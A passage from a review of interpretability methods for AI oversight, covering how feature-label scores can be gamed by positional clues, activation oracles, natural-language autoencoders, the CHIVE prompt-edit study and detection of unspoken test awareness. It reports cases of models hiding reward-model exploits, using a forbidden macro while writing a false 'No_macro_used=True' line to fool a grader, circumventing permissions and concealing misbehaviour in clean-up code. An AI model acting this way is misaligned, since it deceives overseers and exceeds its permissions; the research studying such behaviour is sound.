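To score feature labels, researchers now mostly use detection, fuzzing or variants of them, and more careful researchers choose difficult test passages. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe tests on new examples that should activate the feature and on "hard negatives", which resemble those examples but should not activate it. They also distinguish claims about input from claims about output. A feature might be active on positive reviews, make the model write more positively when turned up, or contribute to the model's judgement of a review, and each of these claims needs its own test.

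*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) uses a good example of a current detection test. One language model writes a label from up to ten of the feature's strongest activations and five from each quarter of the range. A different model then tests the label on separate articles, using up to 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. The test also includes up to 50 harder passages, on which the feature is inactive but one with a similar direction is active. The paper reports separate results for the random and harder passages. A label such as "animals" might do well on the random passages but should do worse on the harder ones if those include passages about wild animals, which fit the label even though the feature is inactive.

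Some papers test labels less carefully. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a version of fuzzing in which a model reads the label and guesses how strongly each of 50 documents activates the feature. This tests the whole range of activation, but the inactive documents are not chosen to be difficult, and the same model writes and tests the labels. *SAEVerbalizer* relies partly on instructing its AI judge to be "conservative" about vague labels and not to reward those that describe only the topic of a sentence. That may help, but the penalty then depends on which labels the judge classes as vague, rather than on whether a label leads to wrong predictions, as it does with hard negatives.

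## Can a label score well when its content plays no part?

A high score should mean that a label's content helped someone predict when a feature would be active, but the test passages can also give the answers away. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes rules that ignore the label and still score higher than AI models that read it.

### The ninth token

Neuronpedia, a website that hosts feature labels, also stores the results of fuzzing tests, in which an AI scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit a label. Chen analysed 1,001 of these tests on 500 random features of GPT-2 small. A typical test has 20 passages that activate the feature and five that don't, each 17 tokens long. Neuronpedia crops the active passages around the strongest activation, so in 91% of them it falls on the ninth token, the middle one. For a feature that responds to pets,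 the ninth token might be "dog" in one passage and "cat" in the next, both marked. In the inactive passages, the marks almost never fall on the ninth token.

Someone could therefore do well without seeing the label by answering "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark. Chen measured this rule's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of active passages it accepts and the share of inactive ones it rejects. Always giving the same answer would score 0.5. The rule scored 0.979, while the AI scorers, which had the label, averaged 0.838.

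Neuronpedia did not store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the code that the website had probably used. Their positions in the inactive passages are the least certain part of the reconstruction. If those positions were random, the rule would score 0.880 on average, and its lead over the AI scorers could be chance. Another rule only counts marks, so their positions don't affect it. The code puts an average of 3.6 marks on each inactive passage and 1.9 on each active one, and the counting rule scored 0.969 by using this difference.

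Other tests have similar flaws. The last row of the table gives correlations, and the others give balanced accuracy.

| Test data | What the rule looks at | Rule | AI scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small (500 features) | Whether the ninth token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small (500 features) | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 (12 features) | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
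| EleutherAI's current software (50 features) | Whether one fixed position has a mark | 0.978 | not tested |
| OpenAI's simulation scores (400 neurons) | Whether the passage is among the first five | 0.227 | 0.160 |

Another flaw in EleutherAI's software is that the label's writer sees ten of the 50 test passages for each feature.

OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first. Predicting activity throughout those five passages and nowhere else gives a higher correlation than GPT-4 achieved with the labels. GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the passages, so it can't have used this rule. But the result shows how well a predictor can score using only information about which passages activate a neuron. A predictor given each passage's true average activation, but nothing about individual tokens, would score 0.288. A vague label that conveys only the topic of a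 passage could get part of its score this way.

Neuronpedia's AI scorers don't seem to have relied on the position of the marks. For 50 of the features, Chen found 16 passages per scorer in which the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer. The scorers accepted nine or ten of the 11 active passages and rejected all five inactive ones, so they seem to have used something else, probably the label. But they tended to be more accurate on features where counting marks worked well, perhaps because they used the number of marks or just because those features were easier.

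A scorer that learns from such data is a bigger worry. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages to predict which tokens activate a feature. It reached a correlation of 0.526 on new features, but an otherwise identical model trained without the feature labels reached 0.438.

### Taking the clues away

Chen fixes this by using text that doesn't reveal the answer. For each of 49 features, Chen took five 64-token passages that activated the feature, with the strongest activation at a random position, and five random passages. The scorer was Jev, a commercial AI model that chooses between fixed answers. It predicted the activation on every token, once from the feature's own label and once from a label shuffled in from another feature.

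| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The feature's own label | 0.331 |
| A shuffled label | 0.013 |
| The best single position for all features | 0.015 |
| The true average activation of each passage | 0.166 |

This is good evidence that the labels' content mattered. A shuffled label is as fluent as the real one and comes with the same passages, so any clue in the passages would have helped with both. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, also did much better with real labels (0.194) than with shuffled ones (0.019).

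For fuzzing, Chen proposes copying the marks from active passages onto inactive ones. No rule based on the marks alone could then score above 0.5 on average. Chen proved this mathematically but did not build the test.

Jev's average score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's cropped passages and 0.331 on the new ones. The cropped passages were also shorter, and the set included fewer inactive passages, so the cropping may not explain the whole difference. The cropping also did not clearly change which features scored best. In Chen's preregistered test, Jev's scores on the cropped passages correlated more strongly with its scores on the new ones (0.73) than with how well the position rule worked for each feature (0.51). Chen's verdict was "ranking harm not shown", but the test used only one scorer and 49 features, and in simulations it did not detect harm until the position clue accounted for about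 60% of the score. A ranking of features within one set of passages may therefore be sound, but comparing scores from tools that crop text differently would be risky.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

A scorer that reads labels carefully can still give high scores to labels that reveal nothing about what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, ran a null control on the whole process of finding and labelling features. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and copies with random parameters. Some copies had never been trained. In others, the researchers had replaced the trained parameters with random numbers of similar size, sometimes keeping the initial representations of words.

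They trained sparse autoencoders on all these models and had Llama 3.1 70B write and test labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. In fuzzing tests, the labels from randomised models scored about as well as those from trained ones.

Scores fell to roughly chance in one control, where Heap and colleagues took a trained model and replaced the numbers that represent each token with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. No feature could then respond consistently to a word such as "small", because its numbers were different each time. In the randomised models, "small" always started as the same list of numbers, so a feature could still respond to it consistently, even in layers that had learned nothing.

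An earlier experiment on a one-layer model had seemed to show the opposite. Researchers shuffled the model's parameters, trained an autoencoder on it and read through the features. Many were active on a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for the others. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would. The two results can be reconciled because people who read the features could see that the interpretable ones were very simple, whereas a fuzzing score does not penalise simplicity.

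Heap and colleagues measured this simplicity by the entropy of each feature's activation across different tokens. If p(t) is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its strongest passages, then:

entropy = −Σ p(t) × log₂ p(t)

A feature active only on "small" has an entropy of 0, while one whose activation is spread evenly over eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if the features there respond to more abstract things. It stayed low in randomised models.

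High entropy alone doesn't mean that a feature is abstract, since the features in the noise control had the highest entropy. Entropy and score together are more informative. In randomised models, the more tokens a feature responded to, the worse its label tended to score. Only the trained model had features that responded to many tokens and still had labels that scored well.

### False labels or trivial ones?

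The example labels that Heap and colleagues give from randomised copies of their largest model vary in quality. One feature was active on the word "small", and its label began "Adjectives describing size", which is broadly true but too general. Another was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and its label described people or entities with authority over something, which is false. A third was active on the letters "lat" in words such as "latimes", and its label began "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts", which is empty.

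The published examples are too few to show how common each kind is. But the labels could hardly have scored so well unless many of them were at least roughly right about which tokens activated the feature. Even so, a label such as "small" doesn't show that the network had learned a concept of size. It reflects only the trivial fact that the network receives different numbers for different words.

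Testing a feature's effect on the model's output can help here. Paulo and colleagues used an autoencoder with random directions as one baseline for their intervention score. Amplifying these random features had no interpretable effect on the output, even in late layers. They also scored labels shuffled across features, as Chen later did.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model, Gemma 2, unchanged. In one version, they forced each feature's direction to stay close to a random starting point throughout training. Labels for these features scored 0.88 on a detection test, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. The labels could still be accurate, because the encoder, which decides when each feature is active, was free to learn. When the researchers fixed the encoder's directions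 at random instead, only about 30% of the features had labels that scored above 0.7. Detection scores therefore depend on whether the encoder has learned sensible patterns in text, but they are poor evidence that the language model uses a feature's direction.

Some measures do distinguish trained autoencoders from random ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares several measures on a model that processes images. It reports that two kinds of score fell clearly with an untrained autoencoder or random activations. On another measure, CKNNA, the untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones.

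### The same feature, scored again

Researchers often use label scores to compare autoencoder designs. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues measured how much those scores depend on the design and how much on the way researchers run the test. They varied one choice at a time on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using about 250 features per model in most experiments. The table shows how much of the variation in scores each choice explained on Pythia. "Passages drawn" means the random selection from the 100 passages that activate a feature most.

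| Score | Source of text | Passages drawn | Model that wrote the label | Wording of the label | Autoencoder design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Detection | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Fuzzing | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
| Purity | 24% | 63% | 7% | 7% | 0% |

The design accounted for 15% of the variation in detection scores on Apertus and at most 3% on the other models. The paper's text and table give slightly different percentages, but in both, the other choices together account for more of the variation than the design does.

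Van der Ben and colleagues labelled one feature five times from different draws of passages and got nearly identical labels, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time. Across all the features on Pythia, the ten with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict, and the same was true of detection scores. A researcher who selects the "most interpretable" features after a single run may therefore mostly be selecting features that scored high by chance.

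Rewording a label without changing its meaning made little difference to simulation and detection scores but changed fuzzing scores a lot. Van der Ben and colleagues measured stability as the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between features, where 1 means each feature's score never changes. For reworded labels on Pythia, stability was 0.86 for simulation, 0.82 for detection and 0.24 for fuzzing. This is a serious weakness in fuzzing, because two labels with the same content should get the same score.

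Some of the instability may be specific to this experiment. The detection test used only ten active and ten inactive passages per feature, and larger tests would give steadier results. The average simulation score on Pythia also ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. Independent random choices for more than 200 features would be very unlikely to move an average that far, so the draws probably differed in some other way as well. A feature may also respond to different things in computer code and in an encyclopedia, so a score that changes with the source of the text isn't necessarily unreliable.

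### One neuron, three meanings

An older experiment shows that a single source of text can be misleading. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT. The ones from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. The ones from Wikipedia began with dates and described events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. The ones from novels described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

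Someone who saw only the Quora questions might have labelled the neuron "meanings of songs". The label would have been accurate for those questions and might well have passed a test on more of them, but it would have been useless for the novels.

Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether this was common. Two people read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern, without knowing whether the sentences were the most activating ones or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the sets of randomly selected sentences, but also in 82% of the sets for random directions in the space of activations. Across four sources of text, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

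The researchers suggest that this happens because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each source occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and resemble one another, but which sentences these are depends on the source. The researchers also found some patterns that held across sources, so a neuron can have a more general meaning. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

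### What should accompany a label score

Which extra results a score needs depends on what its authors want to claim.

| Claim | What to report with the score |
|---|---|
| The label's content predicts the feature's activity | Scores for shuffled labels and for the best rule that ignores labels, on the same passages |
| The model learned what the label describes | The score from the same procedure on a randomised copy of the model |
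| One feature or autoencoder has better labels than another | Scores from several draws of passages, and how well they agree |
| The label holds for text in general | Scores on several different kinds of text |

Van der Ben and colleagues add that every paper should name the text it used and the model that wrote the labels, and should state how many active passages it used and how the researchers chose them. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a difference between two papers' results comes from the features or from the tests.

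Most of this takes little compute. Comparing real labels with shuffled ones doubles the number of predictions, but it doesn't require millions of features. Chen used 49, and the real label did better than the shuffled one for 46.

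## Do written descriptions of a model's activations add to what the transcript shows?

Shuffling labels shows whether their content matters. Prose descriptions of activations also need to be compared with what someone could work out from the transcript alone (the model's input and output text), because an overseer usually has the transcript already.

### From numbers to prose

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take activations as part of its input. In *Activation Oracles*, researchers run the model under study on some text and record its activations at one layer. They then write a question for the oracle, such as "Is this sentiment positive?", preceded by a row of question marks as placeholders. As the oracle processes each placeholder, they scale one of the recorded activations to the length of the oracle's own activation and add the two. The oracle then answers in words.

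The oracle was trained on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about hidden instructions ("What is the assistant's tone?"), some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others asked for the words just before or after the recorded stretch. In one test, the models under study had learned to hint at a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. Across 20 such models, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for examining a model's internals. But its answers were often guesses with no sign of doubt, because it had not been trained to express uncertainty.

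A natural-language autoencoder needs neither questions nor known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built theirs from two copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser is a full copy. It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of an activation, with the activation itself in place of one of the words, and writes four or five short passages.
2. The reconstructor is a copy that keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description and produces a guess at the original activation.
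3. The squared distance between the guess and the original is the error. The reconstructor learns to reduce it, and the verbaliser earns a higher reward when the error is smaller.

The usual score for the pair is the fraction of variance explained:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared distance from each activation to its reconstruction ÷ average squared distance from each activation to the mean activation)

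A reconstructor that always returned the mean, regardless of the description, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average error was 0.50 for the mean and 0.15 for the reconstructions, the score would be 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The reward doesn't depend on whether the description is readable or true. In early experiments, some verbalisers produced garbled text while their scores kept rising. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which had been prompted to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at that point in a text. They then penalised the verbaliser for straying from that style. This training is part of the reason the descriptions read like an AI's account of another AI's thoughts.

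### Finding an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to pick out an activation. They imagine a description in which one clause names words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and another says the state's purpose is to make bad news sound gentler. The first clause may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, removing the second, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score, because the score measures only how close the reconstruction is to the original activation.

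The argument shows that a high score can't confirm the part of a description that an overseer most wants to know about. The second clause could still be true, and the two kinds of clause can't always be separated. For example, "The model plans to end the line on 'rabbit'" both identifies a state and explains its role.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that truer descriptions allow better reconstruction of the activations. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, the error rose more for true claims than for false ones, and more for false claims related to the text than for unrelated false ones, though both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that we would expect the same results if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text's subject, since true claims are usually the closest. All the claims were about the input text, so the test doesn't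 cover claims about what the model was doing with it.

A direct experiment weakly supports their side. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested one small open model, using the reconstructor to turn competing descriptions back into activations and checking which came closest to the real activation. The verbaliser's description of a conversation came closer than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Another language model then changed a single claim in each description, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The original came closer than the altered version only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, so the test may do no better than chance at detecting such changes.

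Denamganaï assumes that the verbaliser's description is true, but it often isn't. If the original claim was also made up, the judge was choosing between two false claims, and some pairs like this would pull the result towards 50%. On the other hand, this judge could compare the claims with the real activation, which a human overseer can never do.

More training may not reduce false claims about the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of such claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that the rate rose when the method was repeated on three open models, even though the descriptions also became more useful for making predictions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues place more trust in claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring words, because such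 claims are more likely to be true.

### Editing a reward into a penalty

Changing the rabbit to a mouse in the description changed the rhyme about half the time. If a description only pointed at an activation, we might not expect editing its claims to change the model's behaviour in a sensible way. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked for a random odd number. It almost always replied with an even one and never mentioned the reward. The verbaliser's descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula included the reward for even numbers. The researchers changed the reward to a penalty, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation at that point.

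The edit made odd answers more common than a random change did. This is better evidence than the rhyme, because steering towards "mouse" might just have made the model more likely to write that word. The edit here contained no odd numbers, but it still changed the answer in the direction its meaning implied.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the answer, but point out that the model may have reacted as it would to a prompt that said even numbers carried a penalty. In that case, the experiment would not show whether the original state was a belief about reward, a memory of the instructions or a leaning towards certain numbers. It might not even test the verbaliser, because a reconstructor that is good at turning words into activations could steer a model with an edited description even if the original description was wrong. Researchers could check this by making the same edit in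 a description taken from an unrelated prompt. If that steered the model equally well, the steering would be evidence about the reconstructor and not about the original description.

The effects were also fragile. The even-number behaviour didn't appear reliably through Anthropic's public service. In the rhyme experiment, replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the "mouse" description had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

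### Whose knowledge is in the description?

Information about a model is privileged if someone can get it by inspecting the model's internals but not by reading its input and output or asking it questions. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbalisers provide privileged information. They used tasks from earlier research, such as naming the currency of a country mentioned in a text. They tested one verbaliser from Latent Interpretation Tuning, a forerunner of activation oracles, and another, Patchscopes, that used a model with no special training. As a baseline, the same model received the original text and the question, with no activations.

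| Model | Trained verbaliser | Untrained verbaliser | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Neither verbaliser beat the baseline on average, so these tasks can't show whether a verbaliser reveals anything beyond the input. A model can name the currency of the United States, for example, without access to another model's activations. The verbalisers may still have used the activations.

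Li and colleagues therefore trained a model on facts that neither verbaliser could have learned, such as the favourite foods and sports of invented people. They then gave the model only a person's name and asked the verbalisers about that person. Both scored zero on every question. When the researchers reversed the arrangement, so that only the verbaliser had learned the facts, the trained verbaliser gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. A faithful reading would have scored zero, since the model under study had learned nothing about these people. With ten or fewer possible answers per question, some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses, but they still came from what the verbaliser itself had learned.

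Activation oracles do somewhat better. *Activation Oracles* reports a similar test with 100 invented people whose attributes were real things, such as foods and sports. Oracles for three open models answered about 14% of questions correctly on average, compared with 5% for models without the oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Together with the secret-word results, this is reasonable evidence that an oracle can sometimes extract knowledge that never appears in the transcript, although most of the answers in this test were wrong.

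The autoencoder's best result has a similar complication. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI auditors investigate a version of Haiku 3.5 that had secretly learned to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score replies during training. The model had been trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of these errors, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Without seeing the training data, auditors with the autoencoder could discover that the model had learned about reward-model errors, which auditors with earlier tools had not reliably managed.

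But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so the invented study was in its own parameters. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to find out what the model has learned, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to know whether the model was using the study when it added chocolate to a recipe.

### Predicting the effect of 1,294 prompt edits

In all these tests, researchers had planted what the tools were meant to find or already knew the answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked whether the tools help with odd behaviour that arises on its own. All four had helped develop activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders or both, so they had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail.

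Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single answer.
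3. Opus then investigates the cause by editing the prompt, usually in 10 to 15 different ways. After each edit, the model answers another 30 times, and another AI model uses the yes-or-no question to count how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge rates how well the results support the proposed explanation, and the researchers keep only the investigations with high ratings.

In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B explained a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9. When Opus renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. Removing the rest of the program made almost no difference. The original names had apparently caused the mistake.

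Karvonen and colleagues treated Opus's written explanations as fallible and used only the measured effects of the edits. They called an edit effective if it changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and ineffective if it changed it by 15 or less, and they left out the edits in between. The ineffective edits were not obviously irrelevant, because Opus had selected each one to try. After the researchers removed edits that changed several things at once or gave results that didn't repeat, 1,294 remained for Gemma.

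The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the transcript, a description of the behaviour, its original frequency and a description of one edit. It then estimated the probability that the edit would change the frequency by at least 30 points. In the baseline, it had nothing else. In the other versions, it could also consult a tool up to five times:

- With the oracle, it chose a stretch of the transcript and asked a question about the activations there.
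- With the autoencoder, it chose up to 32 words or word parts at a time and received a description of the activation at each.
- With the sparse autoencoder, it chose up to 32 positions in the same way and received the labels of the 15 most active features at each.

Opus could not try out the edit or change any activations, because either could have revealed the answer or something close to it. The table shows the AUC for Opus and two other predictors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

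| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and autoencoder descriptions | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and feature labels | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. The tools didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, either, whether or not it reasoned before answering. Scores also didn't improve when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool calls, had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, or gave the predictor the autoencoder's description of every word in short transcripts.

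A ceiling effect probably doesn't explain this, since an AUC of 0.81 leaves plenty of room for improvement. But nobody knows how predictable these edits are without running them, so the highest achievable AUC may be below 1.

### The missing causal link

The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that the edit would change, but it almost never connected the two. Karvonen and colleagues searched the autoencoder's descriptions for an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour, and found one for three of the 479 effective edits (0.6%). The figure rose to 1.2% when they searched the descriptions of every word in the transcript, instead of only the words the predictor had chosen.

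Vaguer hints were more common, appearing for 47% of the effective edits and 30% of the ineffective ones, so they carried some information. But the predictor's transcript-only estimates seem to have already reflected that information, because adding the hints changed the AUC by only 0.001.

The descriptions did influence the predictor. They mostly made Opus less willing to expect an effect:

| | Effective edits it recognised | Ineffective edits it thought effective | d′ | c |
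|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 73% | 26% | 1.26 | 0.02 |
| With autoencoder descriptions | 63% | 19% | 1.21 | 0.27 |

The last two columns, calculated from the first two, show that the descriptions made the predictor less likely to predict a change, but no better at telling effective edits from ineffective ones. This differs from the earlier experiments, where plausible explanations made most judges more willing to accept an answer. The predictor may have predicted "no" more often because the proposed cause didn't stand out in so many pages of description.

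The descriptions helped the predictor in some cases and hurt it in others. In one case where they helped, Gemma had wrongly explained the code "\*&a5" as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, when it was a by-product of the program that had produced the code. The predictor had to judge whether Gemma would make the same mistake if it saw the snippet without the surrounding code. With only the transcript, it gave the right answer a probability of 25%. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned preventing optimisation and never mentioned the surrounding code, which suggested that Gemma was relying on a memorised association. With the descriptions, the probability rose to 72%.

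In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", though the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma had copied "xqc" from the default setting of a different tool listed in the prompt. From the transcript, the predictor gave this explanation a probability of 56%. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions mentioned examples of famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that the default setting didn't matter and lowered the probability to 32%. The descriptions had the right theme, as their developers would expect, but that theme led the predictor to the wrong cause.

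These tools worked on models with planted secrets because an auditor could look in the descriptions for something that didn't belong in the conversation, such as a secret word or a hidden motive. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a parameter name, which is hard to pick out because the descriptions mention many ordinary parts of the prompt.

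The cause may also be absent from the activations, or present in a form that today's tools don't express. Karvonen and colleagues could not tell which. Their result applies to tools that only read activations. Experiments that change activations, as in the Texas example, produce direct evidence of cause and effect, so the researchers had to exclude them.

### Does the model know it is being tested?

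*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post about CHIVE, gives reasons why harder cases might differ. Most of the behaviours the researchers studied were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly, and so be easier to read. In a personal note at the end of the post, one researcher says the tools are most useful where prompt edits can't settle the question. For example, a model might refrain from seriously harming someone only because it suspects a test. To check this by editing prompts, researchers would need a realistic scenario with an opportunity for serious harm, which is very hard to build.

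Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already used the autoencoder to look for unspoken suspicion of this kind. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each of Opus 4.6's responses and flagged the response if any description treated the situation as a test. They flagged two ordinary coding sessions (4%), both of which were conversations about designing tests. On 10 of 16 real tests, they flagged more than 5% of the responses, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a suspicion. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic generally lowered the rate.

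Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing a benchmark's format would behave the same way as a belief about being tested. One description that counted as awareness, "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", supports their concern. GPQA is a well-known set of science questions, and a model can recognise the style without concluding that it is being tested. A person reading the transcript might recognise the style too, so it would have been useful to compare the descriptions with what such a reader noticed.

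The result of another experiment is harder to attribute to the text. The researchers shifted the model's activations towards or away from those produced by a prompt saying it was being tested, and the rate of flagged responses rose or fell accordingly, even when the model wrote nothing about being tested. The model answered the same prompt each time, so the descriptions must have reflected more than the prompt. This shows that the verbaliser can detect a representation of being tested when someone has strengthened it, but not that the representation affects what the model does.

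The rates are also a poor measure of the model's suspicion. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, suspicion appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's own writing, because the 50 random points usually missed the passage where the model wrote about it.

### What system cards leave out

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities and safety testing. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 report using interpretability tools to look for unspoken suspicion of tests, reasoning about graders and negative emotions. Nobody knows the right answer in these cases, and most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

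The post about CHIVE gives two typical findings from recent cards: that a model viewed getting around its permissions as legitimate, and that it knew its clean-up code was concealing misbehaviour. Both describe what the model believed, but the first is reassuring only if the model would have respected its permissions had it thought that getting around them was illegitimate. The researchers advise treating causal claims like this as "suggestive evidence" and checking them by experiment where possible.

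The developers of the autoencoder suggest using it to generate hypotheses and testing them by other means, but the tool may not be needed to generate them. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models descriptions of four puzzling behaviours from the original autoencoder research, without the causes, and asked for five guesses at the cause of each. For every behaviour, the cause that the autoencoder had pointed to was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. An autoencoder could still help an auditor choose between the guesses, but CHIVE tested something close to that.

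Most case studies in system cards don't report what someone could have concluded from the transcript alone. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Claude Mythos Preview used a macro, a programming shortcut, after being told not to, and added the line "No\_macro\_used=True" to its program. The descriptions of its activations contained reasoning about misleading a grader, but anyone who saw the false line next to the macro might have suspected the same thing. If one auditor wrote down their suspicions from the transcript before another opened the descriptions, the card could report which findings came only from the activations.

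## Does training make explanations fuller or emptier?

Most of the studies so far tested explanations from existing models without training them further. But models learn to write explanations during training, so what developers reward could make those explanations more or less informative.

The most common training reward is human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two answers to the same question. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then makes the language model more likely to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure doesn't check whether an explanation helps anyone predict what the language model will do. If raters find an empty explanation as satisfying as a substantive one, training doesn't favor the substantive one.

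Even a slight preference for empty text could have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed the mathematics for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users. To a first approximation, training makes agreement more common if answers that agree earn a higher average reward than answers that don't. The same reasoning should apply to vagueness. Suppose raters prefer a vague explanation to a precise one 55% of the time. In the usual model of such choices, the vague one has a reward advantage of ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) = 0.2. RLHF also penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, training that fully optimises the reward changes the odds of a vague answer as follows:

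new odds = old odds × exp(0.2 ÷ β)

With β = 0.05, the odds of vagueness rise about 55-fold, so a model that was vague half the time would become vague 98% of the time. Real training usually doesn't go this far, but a small bias in the raters can still become a strong habit in the model. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) raises the same possibility for the stylistic habit of writing "X rather than Y".

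Researchers can test whether a reward model is biased toward vague answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) has a language model rewrite an answer so that it sounds broad but lacks detail, then rewrite that version to be precise at roughly the same length. If the reward model prefers the vague version, length is unlikely to be the reason.

### Empty rhetoric in a virtual shop

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured how approval training affected two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They counted empty rhetoric, which they define as fluent, superficially persuasive text that offers no factual or actionable insight. They also counted weasel words (vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim), paltering (true statements that mislead) and unverified claims.

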